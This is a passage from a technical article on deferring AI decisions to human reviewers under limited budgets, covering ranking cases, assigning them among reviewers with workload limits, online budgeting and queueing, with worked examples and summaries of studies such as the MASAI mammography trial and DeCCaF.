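$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\max_{\hat y}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(\hat y, y)\mid x, h\big]\Big] - \max_{\hat y}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(\hat y, y)\mid x\big]$$

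where $u(\hat y, y)$ is the utility of deciding $\hat y$ when $y$ is right. The first term is an average over $h$ because the system has to choose whether to ask before it knows the answer. Their system asks whenever this value exceeds the cost of asking.

Under deferral the reviewer's decision is final, so the gain from review can be negative even where the value of information is zero. If reviewers were wrong in 3% of cases like B, deferring such a case would lose 5 points on average. A system that asked for the reviewer's opinion and then ignored it would lose only the reviewer's time. When a reviewer gives a yes-or-no opinion on a yes-or-no question, the system does best either to follow it or to ignore it (unless the reviewer is so unreliable that the opposite answer is better). The value of information therefore equals the gain from review wherever that gain is positive.

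A reviewer who also gives reasons, or says how sure they are, gives the system more information, and a system that combined its own judgment with the reviewer's might do better than either alone. But in one of their two approaches, Wilder and colleagues got better results by simply adopting the human's answer.

Uncertainty seems a natural guide because evidence has value only if it might change the decision. In case B a change is unlikely, but the reviews are still worth doing because each correct reversal avoids 500 points of loss. If the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time whichever answer is right, they will confirm about 97 of every 100 such decisions and reverse three, about two of them correctly. Most of these reviews would look like a waste of time to the reviewer.

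### Retinal images

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) made an early case for ranking by the difference between the two error rates. It used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness that is treatable if caught early. The decision was whether a patient needed to see a specialist. Each test image had grades from many individual doctors and one grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion, which Raghu and colleagues treated as the right answer.

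The doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%, but on about 5% of the images the doctors were less likely than the algorithm to be wrong. Automating everything on the basis of the averages would lose that advantage. Raghu and colleagues trained two more neural networks, one to predict the algorithm's errors and one to predict the doctors', and ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions. With the best division of images between doctors and algorithm, the error rate fell to roughly 3.5%.

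The 3.5% improvement combines better selection of images with more labour per reviewed image. The total number of doctors' grades stayed fixed, so each image left to the algorithm freed a doctor to grade another one, and several doctors graded the hardest images by majority vote. The smallest budget tested was also one grade for every image in the set, far more than the budget of an operator who can review 0.2% of cases.

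In the experiment, ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty also beat both full automation and doctors alone, though by less than ranking by the two predicted error rates. Ranking by uncertainty identified 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no mistakes, and ranking by predicted error rates identified 44%. This advantage disappeared on a second set of images with noisier grades, because one of three trained predictors placed two of the algorithm's mistakes among the images it rated safest. Ranking by the true error rates, which no operator knows in advance, did much better than either method. So the difference between the two error rates is a better basis for ranking in principle, but a poor estimate of it may be no better than uncertainty.

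### Errors that a reviewer can fix

Reviewers may also find a mistake and be unable to correct it. Park and colleagues studied this possibility using 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong by design. One ranking used only the estimated chance that an answer was wrong. The other multiplied that chance by how easily a reviewer could fix the error and how much it mattered, then divided by the cost of review, which was the same for every answer.

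With a budget of 144 reviews, almost all the answers that each ranking selected for review were wrong. Each ranking left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the lowest share possible with that budget. But the first selected about 43 errors that could be corrected with the available evidence, and the second selected about 102. A measure that counts only the errors found would rate the two rankings as equal.

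No human reviewers took part, and fixed rules determined which errors counted as correctable, so the results show how much the choice of ranking can matter, but its effect in an office may differ. The second ranking favoured wrong figures, which a reviewer can replace from the table, and left every overstated claim unreviewed in the run that Park and colleagues analysed by type of error. When errors were weighted by severity, more error remained after its reviews than after those of the simpler ranking. Overstated claims are harder to repair because the evidence may show that a claim goes too far without showing what should replace it. Many value questions present the same difficulty, so a ranking by ease of repair will also move them down the list.

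### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, was a large randomised test of selective review in routine Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. It compared this practice with a system in which software determined which scans got a second reader. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or above.

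Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report 44.2% fewer readings in the group with AI (61,248 compared with 109,692). At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assumed, this saves about 970 hours of a radiologist's time. Screening with AI also detected more cancers, 338 compared with 262, without a significant increase in false alarms.

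Finding more cancers at screening is not clearly a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

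The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal of showing that the new method was not much worse. It did not establish that the method prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, rose significantly from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

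The saving was possible because the risk was so concentrated. Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of scans that got a second reader contained 85% of the cancers found. The software flagged 490 of those scans as extra high risk, and these contained 136 cancers, more than half of the total.

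MASAI supports concentrating reviews on a small share of cases, but it isn't a direct test of the score above because its software estimated the chance of cancer, not the gain from a second reading. When a tumour is obvious, the first radiologist will see it, and a second adds little. A ranking by gain would send the second reader to scans on which the first is likely to miss something, and some of those may have moderate risk scores. The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing scans for a second reading from the effect of showing radiologists the risk scores and marks. A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the results provide little evidence about leaving decisions entirely to software.

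### When the system estimates its own errors

The mammography software's scores had a measured record behind them, but language models that act as agents often have to judge for themselves when to pass a decision on. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models do this, using decisions people had already made, such as whether a lender approved a loan, a guest cancelled a hotel booking or crowd-workers labelled a comment toxic. The model predicted the human decision, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. Most prompts included an accuracy figure, for instance that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans.

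All eight models escalated less often when the accuracy figure was higher. But the accuracy at which they escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two others, so the fitted line predicted that those two would escalate more than half the time even if they were always right. Models from the same family also differed widely. This threshold was 56% for a small Qwen model and 81% for a large one, while in the GPT-5 family the smaller model was more cautious, at 91%. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't specify how to weigh errors against escalations. But if an operator lets the model choose when to escalate, the reviewers' workload depends on which model is used, and an upgrade may make the queue several times longer.

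With a fixed budget, the operator can avoid this by using the model's confidence only to rank cases, but the confidence must then be comparable across types of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated cases when it wasn't given an accuracy figure. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of comments. With errors of that size, a loan decision with an 80% chance of being correct would be rated at 42%, and a comment decision with a 60% chance would be rated at 87%. The loan would go to the reviewer, although the model is twice as likely to be wrong about the comment.

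When the score accounts for the human's errors, even a bias that multiplies all of the system's estimated error rates by the same factor can change the ranking. Suppose two cases have equal stakes and review times. The system's error rate is 10% in the first and 20% in the second, and the human's is 2% and 13%. The first case should go to review, because review lowers the error rate by eight points there and by seven in the second. If the system's estimates of its own error rate are twice the true values, the differences become 18 and 27 points, and the second case is ranked first.

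DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the models' behaviour. They told the models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes it best to escalate whenever accuracy is below 75%. The small Qwen model made the right choice 62% of the time without this information, 64% with it, and 79% when it could also reason at length before answering. GPT-5-mini rose from 65% to 87% with both changes. Training the Qwen model on worked calculations made it almost perfect, even on a type of decision it had not been trained on.

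The calculations used the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the same cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The model learned the arithmetic of deferral easily but still had no good estimate of its own errors. All eight models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may estimate their own errors better. Until an operator has checked whether they do, it is safer to take error rates from past cases and compute the ranking outside the model.

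### What counts as an error on a value question

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. The six models escalated between 68% and 100% of these cases, and for most models the accuracy figure made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider this appropriate because such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. With a limited budget, however, a policy that defers whatever the system is unsure about could use most of its review hours on dilemmas. Whether that would be a good use of the time depends on what counts as an error.

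*Act or Escalate?* defines the right answer as whatever the person in the survey chose. An error is then a failure to predict that person's choice, so if the same person reviews the case, the human error rate is zero by definition. This raises case C's gain from 5 points to 50 and its score from 0.08 to 0.83, the same as B's. The definition makes sense when the decision properly belongs to the reviewer, as when an assistant asks its user which of two friends to invite. It makes less sense for a moderator whose personal opinion has no special authority, because whatever the moderator on duty decided would count as correct.

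A second option is to compare the system and the reviewer with a verdict reached under better conditions. In the retinal study, several doctors discussed each image. One of Wilder and colleagues' datasets compared pathologists working under time pressure with an expert who had unlimited time. For a value question, the equivalent might be the decision of a panel that had heard from everyone affected. The 0.45 in case C would then mean a single reviewer disagrees with such a panel 45% of the time. The operator can measure this rate by convening the panel for a sample of cases, but must still decide who sits on the panel.

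Majority opinion is easier to collect. Wilder and colleagues' other dataset uses the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the true shape of a galaxy. That is reasonable for galaxies, where the volunteers are all trying to see the same thing, but on a value question it would count everyone in a minority as mistaken. Raghu and colleagues' method for predicting doctors' errors would have a similar problem with value questions. Their network learned from cases in which doctors disagreed, so it would predict a high rate of human error wherever people disagree about morals, and the ranking would leave the most contested questions to the system.

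The stakes can be harder to define than the errors. Multiplying them by a probability assumes that the loss from a wrong decision has a size that can be compared across cases. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that the right way to decide under moral uncertainty depends on what information the competing moral theories provide. Some theories only rank options from better to worse. Others also measure how much better one option is than another, but on a scale that may not be comparable with any other theory's. If the operator of the online service gives some weight to a theory that ranks the privacy of the dead above the wishes of their families without measuring the difference, that theory provides no number to replace C's 100, and the formula doesn't apply to it. The formula also leaves out reasons for human review that are unrelated to accuracy, such as a family's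 wish to have a person decide.

The operator may still be able to rank C without an exact figure for its stakes. With the error rates and review times in the table, C reaches B's score only if its stakes are at least 1,000, twice those of B. If C's stakes are well below that on every view the operator takes seriously, C should wait behind B. If the reviewer's own choice is the standard, the break-even figure drops to 100, and the order depends on how the operator values the dead person's privacy.

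## Dividing cases among reviewers with limited workloads

The ranking so far uses one human error rate per case, regardless of who reviews it. But one reviewer may be good at spotting fraud and another at judging complaints, and each has limited hours. In the running example, four people can each take at most 50 cases a day, so the operator has to choose which cases to defer and who reviews each one.

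Sending each case to the best reviewer for it fails if one reviewer is the best at everything, since that reviewer would get all 200 cases. Leitão and colleagues propose saving such a reviewer for the cases that the other reviewers would most likely get wrong. This is only a rough guide, because those may not be the cases where the best reviewer improves most on the system's own decision.

### A case for the weaker reviewer

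Suppose a mistake in any of three cases carries a penalty of 100 points. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, have time for one case each, and the system decides the third.

| Case | System's error | Ana's error | Ben's error | Gain if Ana reviews | Gain if Ben reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 14% | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 35% | 35 | 10 |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 15% | 15 | 5 |

Ana is the best choice for every case, but case 1 should go to Ben, the weaker reviewer, and case 2 to Ana. This avoids 71 points of loss. Starting with the largest gain in the table would instead give case 1 to Ana and leave case 2 for Ben, which avoids only 50. The first assignment is better because using Ben in place of Ana avoids 4 fewer points of loss on case 1, but 25 fewer on case 2. Economists call this comparative advantage.

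With more people and cases, trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best assignment still has a simple form, with a separate shadow price for each decision-maker:

$$\text{assign case } x \text{ to the } a \text{ with the largest } \mu_a(x) - \lambda_a$$

Here $\mu_a(x)$ is the chance that decision-maker $a$ gets the case right, and $\lambda_a$ is the shadow price of $a$'s time. The same rule works with gains in points. One more review by Ana would go to case 3 and gain 15 points, and one more by Ben would gain 5, so their shadow prices are 15 and 5. Subtracting these prices leaves a gain on case 1 of 25 points with Ana and 31 with Ben, and on case 2 of 20 with Ana and 5 with Ben. Case 3 has no gain left with either, so it stays with the system. If Ana and Ben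 work at the same speed, an hour of overtime from Ana is worth three times as much as one from Ben.

### How DeCCaF assigns a batch

To use these prices, or any other method of assignment, the operator needs to know how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) propose DeCCaF, which estimates these probabilities from ordinary work records and then assigns a whole batch of cases at once.

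The first part of the deferral system is a classifier trained on past cases with known outcomes. At a bank that screens applications for new accounts, the classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent. If that probability is 30%, accepting the application automatically has a 70% chance of being right.

A second model takes the details of a case and the identity of a reviewer, and estimates the probability that this reviewer would decide the case correctly. DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's opinion per training case, because a single model covers the whole team and can apply what it learns from one reviewer's mistakes to the others. Many earlier methods need every reviewer's opinion on every training case.

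The third part is a table of capacities, with a row for each batch (such as a day's cases) and a column for each reviewer. Each entry, $H_{b,j}$, is the number of cases in batch $b$ that reviewer $j$ can take. The operator fills in this table when the system is in use, so if a reviewer is ill, the operator can set their entry to zero without retraining either model. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier on all kinds of cases, because one that specialised in the cases it was expected to keep would do badly if reviewers were absent and it had to handle the rest.

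Finally, a solver chooses the assignment with the most expected correct decisions:

$$\max_A \sum_i \sum_a p_{i,a}\,A_{i,a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i A_{i,j} = H_{b,j} \ \text{ for each reviewer } j, \qquad \sum_a A_{i,a} = 1 \ \text{ for each case } i$$

$A_{i,a}$ is 1 if case $i$ goes to option $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{i,a}$ is the estimated chance that this option gives the right decision. The options are the reviewers and the system's two possible answers, accept and reject. The paper prints this formula as a minimisation, but its text describes maximising correct decisions. The equals sign in the first constraint forces the solver to fill every reviewer's quota, even with cases that the system would decide better. Alves and colleagues mention that an upper limit can replace the equals sign, and an operator who can leave review time unused should make that change.

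During training, DeCCaF gives more weight to examples where a mistake is more serious. This is enough to find the best decision-maker for a single case, but not to decide which of two cases should get a scarce reviewer, because the sum in the formula counts every case equally. A 10-point rise in the chance of a correct decision adds the same amount whether the stakes are 1 or 500. Before running the solver, an operator should multiply each probability by the expected stakes of its case.

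Alves and colleagues use a general-purpose solver from Google, which can take a very long time to prove that it has found the best assignment. In their tests, running it for more than 60 seconds did not significantly improve the results. When each reviewer's limit is a number of cases, faster methods exist. Wu and colleagues use one, minimum-cost flow, to assign cases in batches. If reviews differ in length and the limits are in minutes, the assignment is again a knapsack problem, and a general solver with a time limit is a reasonable choice.

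### The test on bank fraud

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and the assignment methods divided only these alerts. Six scenarios combined two alert rates with three penalties for a false alarm. Each scenario had 25 variations, which differed in the training data and in how much work each reviewer could take.

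The nine analysts were simulated, each with a formula that made errors more or less likely depending on the details of the application and the alert model's score. Data on real teams are scarce. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) wrote in *FiFAR* that they knew of only two suitable public datasets of real decisions. One covers 4,374 X-rays, and the other covers 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 crowd-workers, who saw about 87 each.

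Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The table gives the cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Random assignment | Separate model for each analyst | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
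| 15% | 0.0114 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

These figures imply an average saving of about 13% over random assignment. The method with separate models comes closer to DeCCaF. It sends each alert to the highest-scoring analyst who still has capacity, much like the shortcut that failed with Ana and Ben. Alves and colleagues attribute DeCCaF's advantage to modelling the team jointly, but the two methods also assign cases differently, so we can't tell from the test how much each difference contributed.

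The result in the first scenario was inconclusive because DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of the variations. When false alarms carried the smallest penalty, the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would. DeCCaF still did well in one of the two scenarios with that problem, perhaps because it correctly identified which alerts to leave to the classifier.

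The work was also divided very differently than it would be on a team with few hours. The classifier and each analyst got about a tenth of the alerts, so people handled 90% of them. Even as a share of all applications, people decided more than 4%, over 20 times the deferral rate in the running example.

With a tiny budget, choosing the right cases matters far more than choosing the right reviewer. Suppose two of the four reviewers in the running example recover the full gain from any case and the other two recover 80% of it. If the operator picks the best 200 cases and assigns them to reviewers at random, the team recovers 4,950 points on average. Giving the 50-point cases to the two better reviewers raises this by 9%, to 5,400, and is worth doing because it takes no extra hours. If the operator instead picked the 200 cases at random, the same team would recover fewer than 30 points.

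Collecting the data would also take longer. The models in the fraud test learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would need 58 working days to make that many. The alerts in that test were assigned at random. If a team's strongest reviewer has always had the hardest cases, past records are little help in predicting how the others would do on them.

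A reviewer who gets harder cases may look worse than colleagues, which matters if the employer judges staff by error rates. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every reviewer some randomly selected cases. This allows a fair comparison and provides better data for retraining.

### What an even workload costs

An operator might prefer to divide the work evenly, especially if everyone earns the same salary. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) used labels from real experts to measure how much an even split reduces performance. Their method sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for each decision-maker during training.

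One of the datasets used by Nguyen and colleagues contains images of tissue samples labelled by three experts, who were right 91%, 87% and 99% of the time. The classifier was right 82% of the time and kept about a quarter of the images. Without limits on workload, the best expert got 46% of all images, and the combined accuracy was 97.4%. With an even split, each expert got roughly a quarter, and accuracy fell to 96.4%. Nguyen and colleagues consider this an acceptable loss of accuracy to avoid overworking one person. A hospital might disagree, because the error rate rose from 2.6% to 3.6%, an increase of about 40%.

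An even split can also improve accuracy. On another dataset, with eight experts who were each right about 80% to 85% of the time, the method without workload limits sent more cases to the experts who had done best on the training images. Some of their lead was luck, and they did less well on new images. When reviewers have similar records, an operator has little reason to give one more cases than the others.

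Nguyen and colleagues also tried to control workloads indirectly, by adding a penalty for missing a target. In one test, the classifier was supposed to keep 20% of cases, but it kept none with a penalty weight of 1 and all of them with a weight of 50. A search for a weight in between never converged on the target, and a fixed limit avoids the need for this search.

### Learning who is good at what

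DeCCaF estimates reviewers' abilities in advance from past records, but a new team has no records, and old ones go out of date as people and cases change. Wu and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that learns these abilities as the team works. Each decision-maker $a$, human or machine, has a target long-run share $\alpha_a$ of all cases, and the shares add up to 1.

The algorithm keeps a counter $Q_a$ for each decision-maker, which starts at zero. For every new case, it does the following:

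1. It estimates each decision-maker's chance of being right, $\mu_a(x)$, from the results so far.
2. It assigns the case to the $a$ with the largest $\mu_a(x) - \eta Q_a$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly the counters affect the choice.
3. It observes whether the decision was right and updates the estimate for that decision-maker only.
4. It adds 1 to the counter of whoever got the case, then subtracts $\alpha_a$ from every counter, stopping at zero.

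A reviewer with a target of 25% gains 0.75 on the counter for each case received and loses 0.25 for each case that goes elsewhere. Someone who gets too many cases becomes "expensive", so only cases where they have a large advantage still go to them. The term $\eta Q_a$ thus acts as a running estimate of the shadow price. In a simulation where Wu and colleagues could calculate the correct difference between two decision-makers' prices, 0.481, the counters gave an average of 0.471. (They call the counters "virtual queues", but no cases wait in them; real waiting is a separate problem.)

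The workload guarantee is strong: with two decision-makers and $\eta = 0.5$, neither gets more than eight cases above their target share, however long the algorithm runs. The accuracy guarantee is much weaker. The expected number of correct decisions lost over $T$ cases, compared with the best policy that knows everyone's abilities from the start, is at most $\eta T$ plus the loss from learning those abilities. At $\eta = 0.5$ this limit allows a loss of half the cases, so it is almost uninformative. A smaller $\eta$ strengthens the accuracy guarantee but permits larger departures from the target workloads.

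This trade-off is severe for a team that reviews 0.2% of cases. Each reviewer in the running example has a target share of 0.0005, so a single assignment raises their counter by almost 1, and it takes about 2,000 cases to fall back. At $\eta = 0.5$, each assignment raises the penalty for choosing that reviewer by the equivalent of 50 percentage points of accuracy. Whether a case got a review would then depend largely on how recently the last review was assigned. At $\eta = 0.01$, the penalty rises by only one point per assignment, but the guaranteed limit on excess work rises from 17 cases to 507, about ten days' work for one reviewer. An operator using the algorithm at this scale would need a separate daily cap.

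In tests on eight datasets, the algorithm made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. Its error rate was lower by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points on the dataset where it helped least, and by 4.8 to 10.7 points on the one where it helped most. Most of the decision-makers were machine-learning models. Only one dataset included human decisions, made by a single person who classified 200 noisy images, each used ten times. On that dataset, the error rate was lower by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The main tests used target shares from 20% to 80%, so they provide no direct evidence about very small shares.

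An algorithm that always picks the reviewer who seems best may never get the data to correct a low estimate of another reviewer. Workload limits helped with this because they forced the algorithm to give every reviewer a share of the cases, so it kept learning about all of them. As a result, picking the highest score worked about as well as a method that deliberately experiments.

Wu and colleagues assume fixed shares and immediate feedback on every decision. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the first assumption by letting the available experts change over time and their reliability drift, as may happen when they tire.

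### A budget for training is a different budget

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the number of expert opinions needed to train a deferral rule. The standard method requires every expert to label every training case. If the four reviewers in the running example each labelled the same 2,000 cases, they would do 8,000 reviews, which would take the whole team 40 days. Getting one opinion per case would take ten days.

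DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm picks one expert at random for each training case, then decides whether to ask for that expert's opinion. It is more likely to ask when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. It gives more weight to opinions it was less likely to request, so that its choice of when to ask doesn't bias the result.

On ten datasets with simulated experts, this method matched the accuracy of the standard method using 35% to 40% as many expert opinions when there were two experts, and less than 30% as many when there were more. Part of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert about each case, which alone halves the number of opinions when there are two experts. The experts were also unusually easy to tell apart, because each was always right about one category and guessed on all others.

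The finished rule has no limit on workloads, so it may still send every case to the same person. An operator with few hours needs to limit both labeling for training and reviews of live cases, since they take time from the same working day.

### Assigning value questions

All these methods need a record of who was right. A bank eventually finds out whether an application was fraudulent, but no later event settles whether a customer who missed a refund deadline because of a funeral should get the refund, so the operator has to supply a standard, such as the verdict of a panel. The algorithm will then send most such claims to the reviewer who agrees with the panel most often. This makes decisions more consistent, but if the panel was unrepresentative, it also repeats the panel's bias across those claims, and colleagues who might have objected see few of them.

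Assignment can also protect people from a reviewer's known bias. Some of the simulated analysts that Alves and colleagues created for *FiFAR* were more likely to reject legitimate applications from older customers, and an assignment system could learn to send those applications to someone else. The system would need data on each reviewer's errors by age group, and the operator would have to decide to count unequal treatment of older customers as a harm separate from the total number of mistakes.

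## Cases that arrive over time and wait in a queue

Ranking and assigning cases is simplest when the operator can see the whole day's work at once. Usually, though, cases arrive one at a time, and the operator has to decide on each before knowing what comes next. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2024) study the general form of this problem in *Online Resource Allocation with Average Budget Constraints*, where a decision-maker must permanently accept or reject each request before the next one arrives.

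### Spending a daily total

Suppose the team can do its 200 reviews at any time of day, so the only limit is the daily total. In the running example, 100 of the day's cases gain 50 points each from review and 1,000 gain 5 points each. If these cases arrive evenly from midnight and the operator defers every one, the budget runs out before 4:30 in the morning. The 200 reviews then recover about 1,800 points instead of the 5,500 possible. An operator who defers only the 50-point cases leaves 100 reviews unused but still recovers 5,000 points. Using up the reviews too early is a much worse mistake here than leaving some unused, because about 82 of the 50-point cases go unreviewed.

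The operator can avoid both mistakes by recalculating the shadow price during the day from the reviews left and the cases still expected. At midday, the operator expects about 50 more 50-point cases and 500 more 5-point cases. If 110 reviews remain, the operator should reserve 50 for the large cases and give each 5-point case a 12% chance of review. If 90 remain, that chance falls to 8%. If only 40 remain, the shadow price has risen to 50 points, and the operator should review none of the 5-point cases.

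This calculation needs a forecast for the afternoon. A cruder method adjusts the price $p_t$ after every case and needs no forecast:

$$p_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ p_t + \eta\,(s_t - b)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 if the operator deferred case $t$ and 0 if not, $b$ is the share of cases the budget allows (0.002 in the running example), and $\eta$ sets how fast the price adjusts. Each deferral raises the price and each undeferred case lowers it slightly, as with the counters that Wu and colleagues used to even out workloads. In the running example, with $\eta$ at 1 point, the price would settle around 5 points, and the operator would defer about one in ten of the 5-point cases.

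Waiting before deciding also helps. Xie, Ma and Xin (2026), in *The Benefits of Delay to Online Decision Making*, study problems such as the "multisecretary" problem, in which an employer with several vacancies interviews candidates one by one. They prove that the performance gap between their algorithm and a planner who knows the future shrinks exponentially as the permitted delay grows. An operator who can hold refund claims for a few hours should therefore do so, and compare them before choosing which to send for human review.

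Sometimes the operator doesn't control all the requests for review. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) consider services in which an algorithm flags people, who then become more likely to ask for help. The service picks at random among those who ask. In their example, 10% of unflagged people and 60% of flagged people ask for help, so flagging the top 40 of 100 people produces 30 requests on average. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, so it should flag 60 people instead. If it has ten places, it should flag only 30, so that fewer low-value requests compete with the important ones.

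The first correction adds more value than the second when the value of helping each person is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Chan and colleagues assume. The first raises the total value from 21 to 26, while the second raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1. Crowding out loses more value in the running example because a few cases there are worth ten times as much as the next best.

### Learning the gains while spending the budget

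All these rules require the operator to know what a review would gain. In *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024) study the case in which the operator has to learn this while handling tasks. In their setting, the model is already trained and stays fixed, tasks arrive in sequence, and the mix of tasks may shift.

Some researchers treat deferral as a *bandit problem*, in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the option picked. The options here are the model and the expert, and each consultation of the expert uses part of a fixed budget. Algorithms already existed for bandit problems with a limited resource, known as "bandits with knapsacks". These algorithms typically keep an optimistic estimate of how well each option would do on the current case, and a running estimate of the budget's shadow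 price. A case goes to the expert if the expert's estimated advantage exceeds the shadow price. The optimistic estimates lead the algorithm to try options with little data, and each trial makes that option's estimate more accurate.

DeSalvo and colleagues criticise the assumption of a generalized linear model, in which the chance of success depends on a weighted sum of the case's features. They also object that general-purpose bandit algorithms do not directly target the loss that a deferral system should minimise. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* mentions a further limitation, which is that the operator in this model learns the result of every decision, including the automated ones. A shop that pays a false refund claim may never find out that the claim was false.

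A queue can form even when deferrals stay within the total budget, because that budget doesn't account for when cases arrive. If five cases arrive together while one reviewer is on duty, four have to wait.

### How long a case waits

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and reviews of random length that the reviewer completes at an average rate of $\mu$ an hour while busy. The share of time the reviewer is busy is $\rho = \lambda/\mu$, and the average wait before a review starts is

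$$W = \frac{\rho}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If a reviewer can handle ten cases an hour and eight arrive each hour, cases wait 24 minutes on average. At nine arrivals an hour the average wait is 54 minutes, and at 9.9 it is 9.9 hours, with about 98 cases in the queue. At ten or more, the queue keeps growing. Waiting times rise steeply because a backlog shrinks only when the reviewer works faster than cases arrive, and near full load the two rates are almost equal.

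Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, extends this to a team. SARC is a design for building legal and other constraints into the software that runs AI agents, and one of its parts routes certain actions to people. With $c$ reviewers who share one queue, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lambda}{c\mu}$$

where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that all the reviewers are busy when a case arrives. The Erlang C formula, which the telephone industry has long used to staff switchboards, gives this probability. With $a = \lambda/\mu$, it is

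$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}$$

With one reviewer it equals $\rho$, and the formula for the wait becomes the earlier one. The next table compares one reviewer with four who share a queue, each reviewing ten cases an hour.

| Share of time busy | Arrivals an hour, one reviewer | Average wait | Arrivals an hour, four reviewers | Average wait |
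|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 24 minutes | 32 | 4.5 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes | 36 | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.9 hours | 39.6 | 2.4 hours |

At 90% load, cases would wait 54 minutes if four reviewers had separate queues, more than four times as long as if they shared one. This is a reason not to assign every case to the reviewer who is best at it, since a case may then wait for one reviewer while another is idle. The operator should require a particular reviewer only when the gain in accuracy is worth the extra wait.

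The formulas also show why the operator should not aim to use the full budget of 200 reviews a day. Suppose the system makes decisions only while a reviewer is on duty, and the team covers 20 hours a day with one person at a time. If the operator defers 200 cases a day, ten arrive each hour, which is all the reviewer can handle, and the queue grows without limit. If it defers 180, the average wait is 54 minutes. Giving up the other 20 cases, worth 5 points each, loses 100 points, less than 2% of what the team recovers. The reviewer can use the spare time for audits, which can wait when cases arrive.

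### When a review comes too late

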